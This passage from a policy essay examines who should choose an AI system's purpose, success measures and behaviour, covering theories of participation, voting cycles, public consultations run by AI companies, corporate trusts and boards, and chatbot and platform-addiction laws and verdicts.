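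Steingrüber and Baum point out that the procedure itself needs a justification, since equal votes and open discussion are also values, and some people reject them. Holding a vote on whether to vote would assume that voting is justified. They also worry that principles acceptable to everyone would be too thin to regulate much, while any additions would impose values on people, which Gabriel wants to avoid. They further ask how we can be sure that imposing values is wrong if we are so unsure about morality. They suggest Gabriel could reply that people can be surer of some moral claims than of others.

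Experts might also handle the uncertainty without a vote, by weighting rival theories by how likely each is to be true. Suppose an ethicist gives 60 per cent credence to a theory on which a ten o'clock lock scores +2, and 40 per cent to one on which it scores −5. The weighted total is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the app should leave the lock out. Gabriel objects that people with different credences have no more reason to accept this sum than to accept a single theory.

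Existing agreement on AI principles is a weak basis for deciding who should choose the problem. Gabriel describes a survey of 84 AI ethics codes, which found that they converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness. But companies had written the largest share of the codes, Africa and South America were poorly represented, and the same word often meant different things in different codes.

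### Room to object at every stage

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that any procedure could settle the important questions in advance. Developers often face options that are good in different ways, with no common scale to rank them. A companion that comforts the nurse and one that urges her to ring her sister might be such a pair. More data won't show which is better, and if nobody can object, an engineer will make the choice by writing a formula, without anyone noticing.

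They therefore want channels for dissent throughout development. At the start, developers and stakeholders should clarify "what the system is actually for", whom it serves and how they will judge it. Stakeholders should then be able to challenge what information the model uses, and later whether its objective matches the agreed purpose. Once the system is running, people should be able to leave it, or to complain and get an answer. If developers and stakeholders still can't agree on the design, not building the system should remain an option.

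CarCorp shows why one consultation at the start might not be enough. If borrowers had attended the first meeting, they could have asked why a good lead meant one that suited the dealer. But the team adopted its credit-score cut-off later, so borrowers would have needed a second consultation to object to it.

This approach can make projects hard to finish, because each new participant may bring another disagreement. Dobbe and colleagues recognise the conflict between including people and reaching a decision. They propose settling early only the disagreements that would stop the system from working, and leaving the others for stakeholders to evaluate. But somebody has to decide which disagreements to settle early, and in practice that may be a product manager working to a launch date. If stakeholders object after launch, the design may already be hard to change, which is part of Collingridge's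 dilemma.

### How participation goes wrong

Companies can use consultation to appear to have given people a say. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder. At the bottom she put manipulation, in which officials invite people onto committees to win their support. Dobbe and colleagues note similar concerns that organisations are co-opting participatory design. A simple check is whether the organisers can name a decision that participants could change.

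Organised groups may also take over a consultation. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule would cost ten million users $1 each and earn ten companies $500,000 each. Users would lose twice what the companies gain, but each company could afford a lobbyist, and hardly any user would give up an evening to save a dollar. Choosing participants by lottery weakens this advantage, although companies can still lobby whoever is chosen.

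Even honest participants may have no consistent view as a group. Suppose three equally large groups of residents rank possible purposes for a public chatbot:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Companionship | Job advice | Tax advice |
| B | Job advice | Tax advice | Companionship |
| C | Tax advice | Companionship | Job advice |

Two thirds of residents prefer companionship to job advice, two thirds prefer job advice to tax advice, and two thirds prefer tax advice to companionship. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore make any of the three win. If residents first choose between companionship and tax advice, tax advice wins and then loses to job advice. If they first choose between companionship and job advice, companionship wins and then loses to tax advice.

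Gabriel discusses this problem and Kenneth Arrow's proof that no rule for combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Following Sen, he thinks people can still design tolerable rules. Some questions are also easier to settle by vote. If residents vote on the hour at which a companion should say goodnight, and each prefers hours closer to their own favourite, the middle favourite beats every other hour and no cycle arises.

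Delay also has a cost. Suppose a tutoring system would be worth $20 a month to each of 100,000 pupils. Delaying it six months for a consultation would cost them $12 million in lost benefits. The consultation would still be worthwhile if it had a one in five chance of preventing $100 million of harm, but not if the chance were one in ten. Critics of participation are right to ask for this comparison, but they should also apply it to decisions made within companies, where investors can capture the board and managers can argue for months about a launch.

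### Three decisions about one companion app

The five views conflict less than they seem to once it is clear which decision is at issue. For example, the purpose of an advertising-funded companion app for adults who live alone is to keep them company. Its success could be measured by the share of users who return on the thirtieth day, or by the share who say each month that they regret the time they spent. Someone must also decide how it behaves in particular situations, such as whether it takes the nurse's side against her sister. Most of the writers discussed here were considering other systems, so the table extends their reasoning to this one.

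| View | Who chooses the purpose? | Who chooses the success measure? | Who chooses particular behaviours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide | The company's owners | Its managers | Its engineers |
| Users decide | Users, by picking among the apps on offer | The company, under pressure from users who might leave | Users, through settings or by leaving |
| Everyone affected has a say | Users, relatives and others with a stake | The same people or their representatives | Each user, except where a reply affects somebody else |
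| A fair procedure | The company, within principles the public could accept | The company, if it can justify the measure to users and non-users | The company, applying the agreed principles |
| Open to objection | Developers and stakeholders, who may decide not to build it | The same people, who can reopen the choice later | Staff, with complaints that can change the design |

One could sensibly combine these views by letting the company choose the purpose, a panel of users and relatives choose the measure, and each user choose how blunt the companion should be. Steingrüber and Baum also favour mixing expert judgment with public input, with safeguards against any one AI system becoming unavoidable.

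A say over a model's behaviour is the easiest kind to offer, but written principles leave a lot undecided. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points to findings that in a substantial portion of the examples people label for training, the principles conflict or don't favour either answer. Someone, often a paid annotator comparing two replies, then has to use their own judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that this discretion gets too little scrutiny, and warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process makes a system look more ethical than it is.

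Researchers also disagree about whether the usual training methods give the public any say. According to MINT Research's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that neither collecting people's ratings nor training on a written constitution makes a model's answers to contested moral questions politically legitimate. Steingrüber and Baum reply that these are techniques for putting values into a model, and that a company could use them with values chosen by voters or experts. If so, collecting ratings, even millions of them, does not amount to a public decision about what a chatbot is for.

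The choice of success measure can undo people's influence over either of the other decisions, much as Facebook's points for comments worked against its stated purpose. If the maker let the public write the companion's rules on family quarrels but kept thirty-day retention as the target, its engineers would still have a reason to choose whichever replies brought the nurse back.

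## Surveys, citizen panels, boards and courts: what say outsiders have had

Since 2023 AI companies have asked tens of thousands of people about AI, mostly how a chatbot should behave and sometimes what they would like to use it for. The companies have hardly ever asked what they should count as success or how they should earn money. Boards, attorneys general, legislators and juries have more power than survey respondents, but so far they have mostly limited what companies may do.

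### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains Claude partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to choose between possible answers. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to write one with the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues describe the process in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals.

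The organisers cut 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant. They counted a statement as irrelevant if a constitution couldn't put it into practice. One example was a statement that the AI should report illegal activity. The same rule would probably have excluded a demand that the chatbot carry no advertising.

To protect minorities, the team sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement with support from 95 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other scored 0.475, well below the cut-off of 0.723. Even support of 90 and 80 per cent (0.72) fell just short of it.

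About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on the public's version did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, so participants did change a commercial product, though only slightly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not seek public input on organisational or governance decisions, and they worry that their method might distract people from those decisions.

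### OpenAI's grants and rankings

In *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow. It did not promise to follow the results. It limited the grants to questions about a model's behaviour, which it could test by comparing versions of the model, and left out economic impact and the distribution of benefits. The suggested question of when, if ever, an assistant should offer emotional support came close to problem framing, because participants who answered "never" would have been rejecting much of what a companion app is for.

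According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), opinions often changed in the ten teams' consultations, sometimes from one day to the next, and some teams found that people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI. One team produced guidelines that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported, even on vaccine information. But in each of its sessions, majority voting overruled a small group who felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions.

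OpenAI then set up a team to bring public input into its models. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of between five and twenty prompts that OpenAI had chosen. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes suggested by these disagreements, postponed some and rejected others. It did not check the final wording with the participants.

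OpenAI published these results in August 2025, the same month it confirmed that it tracked return visits. It announced advertising less than five months later. Ranking four answers to a prompt gives people no way to object to the tracking or the advertising.

### Panels on agents and 81,000 interviews

Later consultations have come closer to asking what AI is for. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft and four other companies worked with Stanford University on a forum about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the questions that 503 people in India and the United States discussed, including where users see the most value in agents. The answers could help a company choose between building a shopping agent and one that fills in tax forms. The Collective Intelligence Project ran a related consultation, which its *Frontier AI Agents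 with collective input* describes as being about how much freedom agents should have and how to trade convenience against privacy and oversight.

That round was part of a series that reached more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. The project's *Democracy and AI*, which is the organisers' own account, reports that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. Using a finding to plan a test is a much smaller step than changing what a company sells.

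Anthropic ran the largest exercise. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries accepted. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude asked people what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI's development might go against what they valued.

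These questions are about purpose, and the answers bear on which products to build. The largest group, 19 per cent, wanted help to do their jobs better. Only about 0.7 per cent wanted a romantic connection with AI most. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, they talked about their families. Someone who wanted to automate email turned out to want more time at home. A company that counted finished emails would satisfy the original request but might never learn about the wish for more time at home.

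Anthropic's published interview questions don't cover how it should measure success or earn money. Some interviewees raised the subject anyway, including a Dutch office worker who feared AI "mostly built for ads, spying, and bland output." Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, and a further study would examine whether Claude improves people's lives over time. If Anthropic used that study's results to decide which models to release, it would be changing how it measures success, but so far it has committed only to the research.

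### How the question changes the answer

Claude users do not represent the general public, so Anthropic also commissioned a YouGov poll. YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the results the following June. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. Independent experts had the highest, at 43 per cent.

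Survey respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48 per cent chose curing diseases. Therapy and reducing loneliness were among the least popular choices. People who didn't choose them may still welcome companion apps but think that curing cancer matters more.

Job loss was the most common fear in the poll. Among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed, it came second to unreliability, and far fewer people mentioned it:

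| Worry | Americans choosing from a list | Claude users answering in their own words |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss or economic harm | 64% | 22% |
| Losing the ability to think for oneself | 56% | 16% |
| Misinformation | 52% | 14% |

Part of the gap comes from who answered, since people who use AI at work every day worry less about job loss than people who don't use it at all. But even among American daily users, 54 per cent picked job loss from the list, while only 25 per cent of the North Americans Claude interviewed brought up jobs or the economy. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the list, which reminds people of worries they might not have mentioned otherwise.

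Small changes in wording may also affect survey results. The Collective Intelligence Project reported that 38 per cent of people trust AI to make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. In its review of the year, it reported that 58 per cent agreed AI *could* make better decisions than *local elected* representatives. The figures may come from different survey rounds, so wording may not explain the whole gap, but quoting only one figure would give a very different impression from quoting only the other.

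Broad questions also hide disagreement about details. In Anthropic's poll, 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. When YouGov asked about eight particular areas, majorities wanted more than a minimal government role only in privacy and child safety. When YouGov asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 per cent put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices and 44 per cent chose putting safety before growth. The safety option is the closest any of these questions came to a company's objective, but respondents gave up nothing by choosing it. More people might favour growth if putting safety first meant fewer free messages a day.

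Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares surveys from more than 30 countries and finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### Why support is not influence

A good survey can show which rules people would accept and where they disagree. A panel can show what people think after hearing the arguments, especially if the organisers also question others who didn't take part. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab did this in October 2025, when 254 Americans discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. Its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, compares their answers with those of control groups.

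To show that the public had influence, someone has to find a decision that would have gone differently if people had answered differently. Suppose a company asks the public about 100 of its rules. People agree with 80 and object to 20, and the company changes five of those 20. It can then say the public supports 85 of its rules, but the public changed at most five, and fewer if staff were already planning some of those changes. OpenAI weighed its participants' preferences alongside changes that were already under way, so an outsider can't easily tell which changes the participants caused.

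Taking part can also make people feel more influential than they are. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI after deliberating. The participants had reason to be encouraged by the discussion, but OpenAI had not yet acted on the results.

From 2009 Facebook promised to treat user votes on its policies as binding if 30 per cent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 669,000 people voted, and 88 per cent opposed a set of changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required some 300 million voters, and the company adopted the changes.

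### Boards with a public mission

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In December 2024 it proposed to let a new company run the business, which the non-profit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have challenged this in court. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October.

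The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares. The attorneys general required the directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can stop a model's release.

With these conditions, two public officials protected an existing objective from investors, which is a real achievement. The conditions did not replace that objective, and directors may take profits into account on other questions. OpenAI announced its advertising less than three months after the restructuring. The committee could in principle block an update as flattering as the one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, but the conditions don't specify which success measures the company should use. The foundation is also a shareholder, so it gains if advertising succeeds, and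 those gains help pay for its charitable work.

Anthropic designed its own safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who elect most of the company's directors and may not directly own its shares. In October 2026 Anthropic appointed an astrophysicist, Chris Stubbs, to the trust (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That month the company also filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a single share, held through a company of the seven founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything except the election of the directors the trust elects. The founders lose that majority if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can change by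 amendment.

Anthropic is deliberately making its purpose hard for investors to reverse. Shareholders other than the founders would together have 49.9 per cent of the vote, so the founders could outvote them whether the founders wanted advertisements in Claude or opposed them. The trustees could replace directors who abandoned the mission, but users do not elect the trustees. The trustees choose their own successors, according to the LessWrong writer loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*.

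Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public good. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in deciding how to measure that good. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly." Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, so a user who thinks Claude or ChatGPT has made her life worse can't sue on that ground.

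Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). It is too early to know how the trustees will act when the mission and the share price conflict.

### Laws on companions and feeds

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a user could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must make clear that it is a machine. Operators also need a procedure for conversations about suicide. When they know that a user is a child, they must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material. They must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, so the law does not require a reminder for a fifteen-year-old who talks for 140 minutes.

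The bill that California passed regulates chatbots' conduct, but an early draft would also have regulated their objective. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, which would have restricted what a company could train its chatbot to do. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a second attempt to regulate the objective, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots might foreseeably put engagement ahead of certain safety rules. He feared that it could amount to banning children from using such tools at all.

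European regulators have come closer to influencing how a platform measures success. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that their design creates, including risks to mental health. In 2024 TikTok made a binding promise to withdraw a scheme in Europe that rewarded users with points for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. The Commission suggested changes to the recommendation system and criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. A company that had to reduce that time would have a new success measure alongside its old ones. TikTok rejected the findings, which it can contest before the Commission makes a final decision.

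In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed that doesn't rely on profiling and to stop switching them back to the default. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. The order didn't change Meta's default, and few people change such settings.

### What the juries decided

American juries reached two verdicts against Meta in two days in March 2026, one in New Mexico and one in Los Angeles. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles jurors found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child. The plaintiff, by then a young woman, said she had become addicted to their platforms. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which held the companies liable for designing their services to be addictive, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

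Another trial was due to follow that summer. YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled with the plaintiff, a Florida teenager, who then dropped his case against Meta days before the trial was to start (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*).

Some critics of Meta dislike the verdicts. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) accuses the company of putting growth ahead of users' safety, but warns people to consider what they are cheering for. A general objection to such cases is that design is hard to separate from speech. Endless scrolling does little harm if every post is dull, so a platform that fears lawsuits over its design may remove lawful posts.

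The Los Angeles award came to $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. At its 2020 rate of income, Meta alone would earn that in under 40 minutes, but thousands of other people have made similar claims, so the total could become large. Suppose a feature brings in $500 million a year. If it led to 50 successful claims of $6 million each, the company would pay $300 million and keep the feature. If it led to 100, the company would pay $600 million and do better to remove it. In both cases the company is still trying to earn as much as possible from users' attention, and the damages only change how much one way of doing that costs.

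Legal pressure has changed a product's framing at least once, when Character.ai closed open-ended chat to under-18s, though the company kept selling adults' attention to advertisers.
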